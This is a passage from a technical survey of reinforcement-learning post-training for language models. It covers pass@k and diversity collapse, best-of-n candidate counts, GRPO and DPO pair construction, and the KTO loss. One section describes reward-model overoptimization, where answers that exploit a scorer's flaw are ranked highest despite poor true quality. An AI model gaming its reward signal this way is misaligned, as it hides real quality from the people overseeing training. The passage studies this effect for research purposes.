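A benchmark average can stay flat while a model improves on some problems and gets worse on others, so Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight candidate answers per problem, and tested it on three other benchmarks with 256 attempts per problem.

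The starting model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the test problems. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once. By the end of training it solved only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could.

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, a single correct answer is as likely to fall in the first 256 attempts as in the second 256, and five correct answers would all fall in the second set only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 gains, 21 rest on one correct answer and only three on five or more. Of the 152 losses, 32 are problems that the starting model had solved at least five times. Training apparently enabled the model to solve a few new problems but made it unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

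Much of the fall in pass@256 came late. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining. If one of eight candidates is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most.

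They then trained a model only on problems for which all eight candidates were wrong. GRPO provides no training signal in this case, but their algorithm still penalises the wrong answers, so the policy became less likely to repeat them. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more correct candidates tended to lower pass@256.

However, a model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts will still fail eight times in a row 87% of the time. The experiment may therefore have made rare answers more common without creating new ones.

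Yuan and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by how much pass@16 could still rise with further training. Problems with no correct candidates out of eight get about two thirds of the weight, and those with four or more get none. The method also weights rewards for correct answers less than penalties for wrong ones.

| Benchmark | Starting model's pass@256 | After ordinary policy-gradient training | After Bayesian Boundary Gating |
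|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30, and each method had only one training run. The table is good evidence that training needn't destroy the starting model's coverage, but weaker evidence that training extends it.

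Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the narrowing comes from an earlier stage of training. They built a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and began reinforcement learning at various points during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school maths from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 rose too. When they first trained the model to imitate worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that imitation had already taught the model the solutions, leaving less to discover.

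Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and Yuan and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, and ordinary training didn't raise pass@256 on their harder benchmarks. Bansal and colleagues' comparison with the untrained model is also imperfect. They gave that model eight worked examples in the prompt because it couldn't reliably follow instructions, whereas the trained models saw no examples and had been rewarded for using the right format. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the main results leave them out. On harder maths problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective until the researchers added more maths to the pretraining data.

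Training has produced a larger shift in search agents. In *KARL*, Databricks AI Research (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, an openly available model, to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The researchers trained one version to write reports on biomedical questions. A report can be partly right, so they measured max@k, the best score among k attempts. Training raised max@k at every k they tested, up to 16. The trained model's best report out of two scored higher than the starting model's best out of 16.

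A second version was trained to find the one person, place or thing that fits several clues. Of the prompts that the starting model had failed 16 times, the trained model solved 37% at least once in 16 attempts. Some of these successes could be luck, because if each prompt had a 3% chance of success per attempt, 16 more attempts by the unchanged starting model would solve 39% of the prompts.

In Zhou's experiment, GRPO was still ten points ahead at 16 attempts. Luck is a poor explanation for the improvement in the reports, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out reweighting. After training, Yang and colleagues' models also needed only one or two attempts to match their earlier results with 16 or more, and most of that advantage had disappeared at 256 attempts.

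Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the test with the most attempts per problem. In *Ring-Zero*, they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase, in which the model becomes more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that the number of newly solved problems peaked early.

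Unlike the smaller models, the trillion-parameter model didn't lose coverage after the early gains. One possible reason is the KL penalty, which Tang and colleagues used at this stage and Yuan and colleagues did not. When Zhou added such a penalty in a single run, pass@256 rose from 68.4% to 70.3% and pass@1 fell from 25.0% to 23.8%. Tang and colleagues still regard knowledge from pretraining as a firm upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

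### How a few changed decisions can produce a new answer

Reweighting individual tokens can make an almost impossible answer much more likely. Suppose a solution depends on ten independent decisions, and the starting model gets each one right 30% of the time. It gets all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises each probability to 80%, the model solves the problem 11% of the time. Pass@256 rises from almost zero to almost 100%, although the starting model already made each decision correctly fairly often.

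Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the important changes can be this sparse. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the starting model, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the starting model's, which happened at about 4% of positions.

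This mixture solved 18.4% of the problems on the first attempt, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training. The inserted tokens influenced all the text that followed. The mixture's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's and almost twice as long as the starting model's.

The first inserted token was always "Alright". Just forcing the starting model to begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%, achieving about a third of the full gain. The later insertions added another 5.2 points. Most of that benefit depended on the specific tokens the trained model picked. Inserting the starting model's own most likely token at the same kinds of positions brought the score to only 14.7%.

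Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the gain without training, by sampling in a way that exaggerates the starting model's existing preferences. On MATH-500 this raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after training, and on AIME it brought no consistent improvement. The sampling method is approximate, and on AIME it left more answers unfinished. Still, the result suggests that training does more than make the model's most likely answers even more likely.

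Verma's measurements on the 14-billion-parameter model are consistent with this. Across 2,048 tokens of maths solutions, training changed the probabilities most where the starting model's next-token predictions were most uncertain. The most uncertain 10% of tokens accounted for 70% of the total change.

A model can learn the right decisions from easier problems that need only a few of them, as one did on Prakash and Buvanesh's star puzzles. It then doesn't have to sample the complete solution to a hard problem by chance.

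On this account, the first two views are each partly right. Training depends on successes that the model samples, but those successes can come from other prompts, and the trained model can give answers that the starting model would not find even in thousands of attempts.

### What happens to variety

Training also made the answers less varied in the same experiments. In 16 answers to an AIME problem, the starting model used 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model used 3.2. A fixed opening is harmless in itself, but the range of solutions also seems to shrink. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, though the trained model was slightly better on a single attempt. The mixture kept more of the starting model's variety because the starting model still wrote most of the text.

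Policy-gradient training narrows the range of answers a model produces by reinforcing common answers more often. If a problem has two correct solutions and the policy samples one nine times as often as the other, that one receives nine times as many updates. Its lead then grows, even though the checker rewards both equally. The score on a single attempt doesn't show this narrowing.

Stopping training earlier is a simple remedy. When Yuan and colleagues stopped one algorithm after five passes instead of 20, pass@256 on MinervaMath was higher (79.4% versus 77.9%), but pass@1 was lower (36.0% versus 38.9%). Stopping early is therefore better for software that can check hundreds of attempts and benefits from variety, but worse for someone who reads only one answer.

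### What pass@k leaves open

A low score doesn't prove that an answer is impossible. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so at a temperature of 1 any text is possible in principle. With enough attempts, both models in the two-problem example would solve both problems. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its success rate is unlikely to be above about 1.2%, but it can still be above zero.

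A rising score doesn't prove that an answer is new, either. If the probability of a correct answer on each attempt grows from 0.1% to 1%, pass@256 on that problem rises from 23% to 92%. This may explain how Zhou's protected prompts could improve pass@256 even though, in Zhou's view, they added no kind of solution that the starting model lacked.

Sampling settings also complicate the comparison. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all tested at a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that group can't appear, however many attempts the model gets. Training usually makes the probabilities more uneven, so the same settings may exclude more tokens for the trained model than for the starting one.

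Lucky guesses are a separate problem, because most of these checkers test only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. A starting model may therefore "solve" some problems at large k without any sound reasoning, and a trained model that repeats the same wrong answer would lose those lucky hits without losing any ability. Yuan and colleagues also scored generously, accepting a response if any of its boxed answers was correct.

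Which answers count as new depends on the starting model. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning expanded the range of solved problems when it began from the pretrained model and narrowed it slightly when it began after imitation training. Reinforcement learning also has less to discover when a maths model's pretraining included many worked solutions, so the same method can appear to produce new answers in one study and only select among existing ones in another.

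### From correctness checks to human preferences

Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks with automatic correctness checks. Yang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, as Databricks did for its reports, but these judges checked facts, not preferences. The closest any of these studies came to preference training was when Yang and colleagues applied DPO to a fixed set of preference pairs for comparison. DPO changed accuracy by less than one point in 10 of 12 tests, while online reinforcement learning raised it by about 10 points on average on three of the four benchmarks. They reported only single-answer accuracy for DPO, so it is unclear whether its curve would have crossed the starting model's.

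The loss of variety probably carries over to training on human choices. It comes from repeatedly reinforcing the sampled answers that the judge likes, and this works the same way whether the judge is a program or a person. Bai and colleagues saw it in such training. The effect on users depends on the request. Someone who asks why the sky is blue loses little if the model always gives the same good explanation, but someone who asks for ten story ideas loses a lot.

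The argument about ten decisions should also apply to open-ended answers. A good explanation depends on many choices about what to include and how to phrase it. Preference training can make each good choice more common until the model regularly makes them together, which it almost never did before. It can do the same with bad choices, as when DPO took a model from about six bold sections per answer to 81.

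Repeated failure is less of an obstacle when people rate the answers, because they can reward small differences between mediocre ones. The results on maths may therefore underestimate how much preference training can change a model in small steps.

The pass@k test is harder to transfer to preference-based fine-tuning. It needs a clear line between success and failure and a judge that almost never approves a bad answer. If a reward model wrongly approves 1% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never writes a good answer has a 92% chance of appearing to succeed within 256 attempts. Human raters would avoid some of these errors, but they would need a great deal of time to compare hundreds of answers to every prompt.

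A better test for preferences would compare the trained model's typical answer with the starting model's best of k answers, and find how large k must be before raters prefer the starting model's. Unlike pass@k, this test has no ceiling at 100%, so a trained model could keep its advantage even at a large k. *KARL* comes closest to this test with its biomedical reports, which received graded scores. The trained model's best of two reports beat the starting model's best of 16. But the grader looked for particular facts, and human raters would also care about clarity and tone.

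## How many candidate answers per prompt are worth drawing?

Each extra candidate gives a scorer more to choose from but helps less than the one before. If the scorer is imperfect, extra candidates can make the chosen answer worse.

### What the best of n gains

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution. The best of n draws falls below a level x only if all n draws do. The probability of that is Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The average quality of the best draw, in standard deviations above the mean, is therefore

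E_n = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve. For two draws this gives the 0.56 used earlier, and larger numbers need a computer.

| Candidates (n) | Gain with a perfect scorer | Gain with a scorer of correlation 0.5 | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 3.17 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.37 | 4.30 |

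Going from 2 candidates to 16 increases the gain by 1.2 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 200 adds just under 1 more and takes 184 more draws. For a large number of candidates n, the gain grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so squaring n raises the gain by only about 41%.

The third column allows for a scorer that makes mistakes. If its scores correlate with true quality at r, and both follow normal distributions, the true gain is r · E_n. A scorer with r = 0.5 ranks two random answers correctly two thirds of the time. With 16 candidates, its true gain is 0.88, less than the 1.03 a perfect scorer gets with four.

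The last column measures how far best-of-n selection moves the distribution of answers away from the policy's own. An answer that beats a fraction u of the policy's answers becomes n · u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is an upper bound because some draws may be identical or have the same score. Selection uses this divergence efficiently. A change of distribution with a KL divergence of D can raise the average of a normally distributed quality by at most √(2D) standard deviations. That limit is 1.92 for best-of-16 and 2.93 for best-of-200, and selection with a perfect scorer achieves over 90% of it in both cases.

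### How selection can make answers worse

In the normal model, drawing extra candidates is never harmful, even with a poor scorer. It becomes harmful when a scorer's worst mistakes are among its highest scores. Suppose a scorer is perfect except on the 1% of answers that exploit a flaw in it. It ranks these above all the others, although their true quality is two standard deviations below average.

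With the same scorer, drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them exploits the scorer's flaw. With 5 candidates, the chance is 5%, and the selected answer is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean. With 16, the average rises to 1.2. With 64, the chance is 47% and the average falls to 0.3. With 200, the chance is 87%, and the selected answer is on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean.

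Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this effect in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and used the smaller models to select the best of n answers. As n grew, the large model's score first rose and then levelled off or fell. It followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The αd term matches the normal model, in which the gain grows with d, and the βd² term represents the growing loss from the smaller reward model's errors. In their 2024 comparison of online and offline training, described earlier, Tang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in trained policies.

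### Two hundred candidates for one preference pair

To build pairs for DPO, developers usually score several candidates per prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works better with more candidates. They used four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after imitation training, and their developers' own chat versions of both. The reward model ArmoRM scored the candidates. AlpacaEval 2's language-model judge assessed the trained policies, with a correction for its preference for long answers.

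The table gives the win rates for the Llama chat model, which had the clearest decline.

| Candidates per prompt | Best paired with worst | Best paired with a candidate about 2 standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.8% | |
| 2 | 31.9% | |
| 5 | 45.2% | |
| 20 | 46.9% | |
| 60 | 43.0% | |
| 200 | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% | 49.1% |

Increasing the number of candidates from two to five added 13 points, but increasing it from five to 400 lowered the result by three points. The other models also improved between two and five candidates. Beyond five, neither imitation-trained model improved consistently, and the Mistral chat model improved slightly before it declined.

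To find out which pairs work best, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 candidates per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, producing 84 policies. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two below it. Every policy did at least as well as its starting model.

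They repeated 11 of these pairings on the Llama chat model with 400 candidates per prompt.

| Rejected answer | Win rate when the chosen answer has the highest score | Win rate when the chosen answer is 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
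| 1 above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 above | 28.4% | |

The model learned little from pairs with similar scores, as one would expect. Surprisingly, in the first row, replacing the lowest-scoring answer with a merely poor one raised the win rate by 7 to 11 points. Single runs on this test can vary by several points, as Xie and colleagues found with XPO, but the lowest-scoring answer did badly in both columns and at both sample sizes.

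Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting. Training on the most extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They argue that the score gap between the best and worst answers grows with n until the loss provides almost no further training signal. This can't be the full explanation, since DPO uses only the order of the two answers, not their scores. The gap was also smaller when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean, yet rejecting the lowest-scoring answer did even more harm in that case.

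A simpler explanation may be that the worst of 200 answers is a kind of failure that the policy produces only about once in 200 attempts. For example, the answer might break off in the middle or repeat endlessly. Learning to avoid such failures does little to correct the policy's ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to appear in the worst of five answers.

The researchers' practical recipe fits this explanation. They select the chosen answer from all n candidates and use the worst of a random five as the rejected one. This stands in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, although under the normal model the worst of five averages only 1.16 below. With this recipe, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except that the Llama chat model dropped slightly between 100 and 200.

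The extra gain is small for the amount of sampling. On the Llama chat model, pairing the best of 400 answers with one two standard deviations below the mean beat the researchers' own five-candidate result by 3.9 points. But Meng, Xia and Chen, whose training set-up they followed, had reported 48.2% with five candidates, only 0.9 points below the 400-candidate result. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, the same team had reached 53.7%, also with five candidates. Changing the loss function therefore made a larger difference than drawing 80 times as many candidates.

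### Larger groups for policy-gradient training

GRPO and its relatives train on the whole group of candidates. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what the group size does when a checker marks each answer right or wrong. If k of G answers are correct, the GRPO update for the prompt is

√(k(G − k)) / G · (s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ is the average direction of parameter change that makes the correct answers more likely, and s₋ is the same for the wrong ones. In a group of eight, the first factor is 0.5 if four answers are correct, 0.33 if one is correct and 0 if all or none are. The formula applies to the first update on fresh samples and leaves out the KL penalty.

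A group needs at least two answers to contain both a right and a wrong one. In a group of two, a correct answer gets an advantage of +1 if the other answer is wrong and 0 if it is also correct. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average advantage of a correct answer is 1 − p, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Averaging over many pairs therefore provides the baseline that a large group estimates at once. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *It Takes Two* that two candidates per prompt kept 98.1% of the performance of 16, with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time.

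That percentage includes the ability the starting model already had. If training with 16 candidates had raised a score from 40 to 60, keeping 98.1% of 60 would mean keeping about 94% of the improvement, which is still a good result for an eighth of the samples.

### Dividing a fixed number of samples

Many experiments increase the number of candidates without reducing the number of prompts, which also increases the total number of samples. The gains still usually level off. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), going from 5 to 8 candidates improved a model's average score on image-based reasoning by 1.0%, but going from 8 to 16 added only 0.2%. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 8 to 128 candidates with rewards that came partly from an AI judge. The score on one task rose from 0.17 to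 0.65 at 64 candidates, then fell to 0.55 at 128. On another task, it rose from 0.53 to 0.63 at 32 candidates and then barely changed.

A fairer test keeps the total number of candidates fixed, so that doubling the candidates per prompt halves the number of prompts or updates. These experiments have mostly used automatic checkers to score answers. How the total is divided seems to matter little between 4 and 32 candidates per prompt. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared 8, 16, 24 and 32 candidates with a fixed batch size and found nearly identical learning curves. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.7 on six maths benchmarks after one pass through the training questions with four candidates each, and 50.6 after half a pass with eight. A full pass with eight candidates, which doubled the total, reached only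 52.3.

The best group size also depends on how long training lasts. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Small groups did better when computation was scarce, and large ones did better when it was plentiful. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 candidates with 64 and found that the model learned more from each training question with 64. With 5, it learned more per unit of computation early on, and the smaller group kept a clear advantage on questions that were hard for the starting model.

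Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, made the broadest comparison, using about 120,000 hours of GPU time and an automatic checker. They defined the total number of samples as prompts per batch times candidates per prompt times updates. With the batch fixed at 32 prompts, they looked for the best number of candidates per prompt at each total. Models trained with few candidates improved quickly and then levelled off, while those trained with many started slowly but improved more, so the best number rose with the total.

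For problems the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number of candidates rose to 512 and stayed there, although the researchers tested up to 2,048. For problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number levelled off earlier, and 512 candidates gave a lower final score. These limits vary by model, as two others had already stopped improving, or had got worse, at 128 candidates on their easier problems.

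Harder problems call for fewer candidates because a hard collection includes problems that the policy almost never solves, and large groups spend hundreds of samples on each of them. Smaller groups allow more updates on problems where the policy has begun to succeed. The right size also depends on the goal. On the hard problems, Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups were better for solving a problem at least once in four attempts, and smaller groups were better for solving it all four times. They found the opposite on the easier problems.

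Very large groups may help most when a model has stopped improving. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps, again with automatic checkers.

| Version | Samples drawn | Maths | Programming | Logic and other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 candidates per prompt | 10.4 million | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
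| 512 candidates per prompt | 11.2 million | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |

One reason to expect such a gain is that a correct answer can lose probability when the policy doesn't sample it, as answer C did in the worked example of a single update. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in 15% of groups of 16 but in 99% of groups of 512. The share of samples from groups with both right and wrong answers also rose, from 41% to 62%. But the run with 512 candidates also used eight times as many samples per step and a higher learning rate, so group size may not explain the whole difference. The researchers didn't test any group sizes in between.

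### More prompts or more candidates

Splitting a fixed number of samples among more prompts doesn't reduce the average number of correct answers if the policy is equally likely to solve each one. If it solves each problem 5% of the time, 64 samples contain 3.2 correct answers on average, whether they all go to one problem or are split evenly among eight. The split affects how many different problems those answers come from.

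Bay and Yearick calculated the share of tied groups for 215,608 maths problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts. The table applies their figures to a budget of 6,400 samples.

| Candidates per prompt | Prompts reached | Share of prompts with right and wrong answers | Useful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,600 | 41% | 656 |
| 8 | 800 | 56% | 448 |
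| 16 | 400 | 68% | 272 |
| 64 | 100 | 83% | 83 |

Larger groups waste fewer prompts, but they cover so few that the number of useful prompts falls. Using many prompts with few candidates each should therefore work better when suitable prompts are plentiful, each prompt teaches something that helps with others, and training is short. But groups can be too small. In *Search-E1* (2026), cutting groups from five to three lowered a search agent's score by 0.9 points, because many groups of three contained only failures or only successes.

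Drawing many candidates for each of a few prompts makes more sense when prompts are limited and training reuses each one many times. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to interference, in which updates for some problems make the policy worse at others. With the same number of samples, groups of 128 candidates improved the easier problems more evenly than groups of eight, which left more of them almost unsolved. But a very small set of prompts limits the useful group size. Performance improved up to 512 candidates with 6,000 training problems; with 500 problems, it peaked at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

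### Why the candidates need to differ

The gain from best-of-n selection is E_n times the standard deviation of quality among the policy's answers. If that standard deviation halves, drawing 16 candidates gains 0.88 original standard deviations, less than the 1.03 that four candidates gained before. Training tends to make answers more alike, so the same number of draws becomes less useful as training continues.

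Exact repeats don't help a selector. In the earlier example of a policy with three possible answers, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, a group of 16 contains 2.1 different answers on average, and a group of 64 contains 2.5.

In policy-gradient training, near-copies with the same reward produce nearly the same parameter update. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) therefore proposes filtering out similar candidates to keep a varied set. But similar candidates can be useful when their rewards differ, because two solutions that match until one makes a mistake show the algorithm where the mistake is. Wu and colleagues prove that contrasting a right answer with a wrong one cancels noise that the two answers' updates share. If the updates have a correlation of 0.8, the best-weighted contrast has 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the variance of the right answer's update alone.

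### Temperature and other sources of variety

Raising the temperature makes candidates more varied, but it also makes bad tokens more likely. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and at a temperature of 1 the policy chooses at each position between a good token with 99% probability and a bad one with 1%. Then 13% of answers contain no bad tokens. At a temperature of 0.7 the figure is 75%, and at 1.2 it is 1.4%.

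Developers often limit this damage with top-p, the cut-off described earlier that excludes the least probable tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, the bad token in this example would never appear.

The best temperature therefore depends on the number of candidates. Suppose a higher temperature increases the spread in quality by 20% but lowers the average by 0.3 standard deviations. With two candidates, the expected quality of the best answer falls from 0.56 to 0.38. With 16 it rises slightly, from 1.77 to 1.82, and with 200 it rises from 2.75 to 3.00. The higher temperature gives better results from about ten candidates upwards, provided that the scorer can recognise the best one.

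Developers can also vary the instructions. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) drew some candidates with an added system instruction for verbose answers and others with a plain one. An AI judge gave the verbose candidates lower average scores, 3.53 against 3.78 for the larger model and 2.79 against 3.25 for the smaller one. Such candidates can still be useful, because a preference pair also needs a rejected answer. But if the rejected answers mostly come from one kind of instruction, the policy may learn to avoid that instruction's style instead of the mistakes.

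### Four candidates in current practice

Recent projects that build preference pairs often draw only a few candidates. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes Japanese models whose developers drew four answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. An AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers, and the developers paired the best with the worst. They kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 on a ten-point helpfulness scale and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy wouldn't learn to prefer a certain length. This left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger one.

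*CantoneseLLM v2* also used four candidates, at a temperature of 0.7, but required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. Both projects trained on AI judgements of these pairs, with no human labels. Neither tested whether more candidates would have helped.

Four is a sensible number for this method. Under the normal model, the best and worst of four answers are about two standard deviations apart on average, which is enough for a clear comparison, and the worst is rarely an extreme outlier. The filters then remove prompts on which all the answers are poor or about equally good.

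### How many to draw for easy, middling and rarely solved prompts

When a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the number worth drawing depends mainly on the policy's current success rate. The last column of the table, from Bay and Yearick, gives the group size at which the average update reaches 95% of the strength it would have with an unlimited group.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 that are tied | Candidates for a 95% strength update |
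|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 11 |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | 14 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 36 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 69 |

The last column doesn't take cost into account. At a success rate of 5%, a group of eight produces 54% of the full strength. Eight such groups on different prompts use 64 answers, slightly fewer than one group of 69, and will usually teach the policy more if enough suitable prompts are available.

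When the policy solves a prompt more than about 90% of the time, two to four candidates are enough to confirm that the prompt is easy, and training can then mostly skip it. Drawing more would reveal an occasional failure, but the policy has little left to gain on these prompts.

Prompts of medium difficulty should get most of the sampling budget. Eight to 16 candidates provide nearly all the available signal, and the experiments with fixed totals found little difference within that range. Groups of 64 or more make sense for a long training run that returns to the same prompts many times, or for a policy that has stopped improving.

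For prompts that the policy solves less than about 10% of the time, drawing candidates in stages is better than giving every prompt a large group. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) adjusts the number of candidates to each prompt, because a uniform eight wastes samples on easy questions and can still produce no correct answer to a hard one. To measure how many attempts different questions need, the researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model one attempt at each maths question, then repeatedly doubled the total attempts for those still unsolved. A training run could do the same and stop at 64 attempts, which give a prompt with a 5% success rate a 96% chance of at least one success. If none succeeds, the run can return to the prompt after the policy has learned from easier ones.

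Open-ended prompts don't have a success rate, so developers have to use the spread of scores instead. Four to eight candidates are a reasonable start for building preference pairs. If their scores are nearly equal, developers should first change how they produce the candidates, since more draws from the same narrow distribution will add little. Going beyond about 16 is worthwhile only if the scorer remains reliable on its highest-scoring answers. People can check this by comparing the best of 16 with the best of 64 on a small set of prompts before developers pay for 64 on every prompt.

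## Can thumbs on single answers replace comparisons between candidates?

A deployed assistant usually shows one answer to each prompt, so its users have no candidates to compare. Only a few rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can still train on these ratings, and Meta has done so with data from its live products. But a thumbs rating carries much less information than a choice between two answers, and it partly reflects things other than the answer's quality.

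### Learning from one answer per prompt

Training needs differences between answers. When only one answer is shown per prompt, the differences come from having many users. If 1,000 people ask why the sky is blue, random sampling gives them many different answers, and some of those get a thumbs-up. Most prompts are rarer, but the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so it can learn that people like short, direct explanations from thumbs on answers to thousands of unrelated questions.

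The baseline also has to come from other prompts. GRPO compares each answer with the average for its own prompt, but a single answer is its own average, so its advantage would always be zero. The average over all prompts can serve as the baseline instead. If users approve of 5% of all answers, and approval counts as 1 and anything else as 0, an approved answer is 0.95 above that average and every other answer is 0.05 below it. This baseline ignores difficulty, so a routine answer to a simple question can easily receive a higher advantage than an excellent answer to a hard one.

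### The KTO loss, term by term

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed the best-known method for training a policy directly on thumbs. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The loss for one answer is

liked: λ_D · (1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ))

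disliked: λ_U · (1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ))

The implicit reward, r, is log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the same log ratio as in the DPO loss. It starts at zero, rises as training makes the answer more likely and falls as training makes it less likely.

The reference point, z₀, measures how far the policy has moved overall from the starting model. In theory it is the KL divergence between the two, but computing that would require new samples at every step. Instead, the software pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averages r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, the software uses zero.

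Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1, and a liked answer has doubled in probability, so r is 0.69. If z₀ is still zero, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.483. If z₀ has also risen to 0.69, the loss stays at 0.5. The loss on liked answers therefore falls only if their probability rises by a larger factor than that of unrelated text. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school maths fell from 53.5% to 49.5%.

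The reference point z₀ changes only the strength of an update. A thumbs-up always raises the answer's probability, and a thumbs-down always lowers it. The update is strongest when r equals z₀ and weakens as r moves away from it in either direction. With β at 0.1, a liked answer whose r is 50 below z₀ gets only about 3% of the maximum update. That helps if the thumbs-up was a mistake, but it hurts if the answer is a good one that the policy has yet to learn.

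The weights λ_D (desirable) and λ_U (undesirable) correct for an imbalance between the numbers of liked and disliked answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the liked answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the disliked ones. With 1,000 liked answers, 10,000 disliked ones and λ_U at 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. For a goal such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the disliked answers more total weight.

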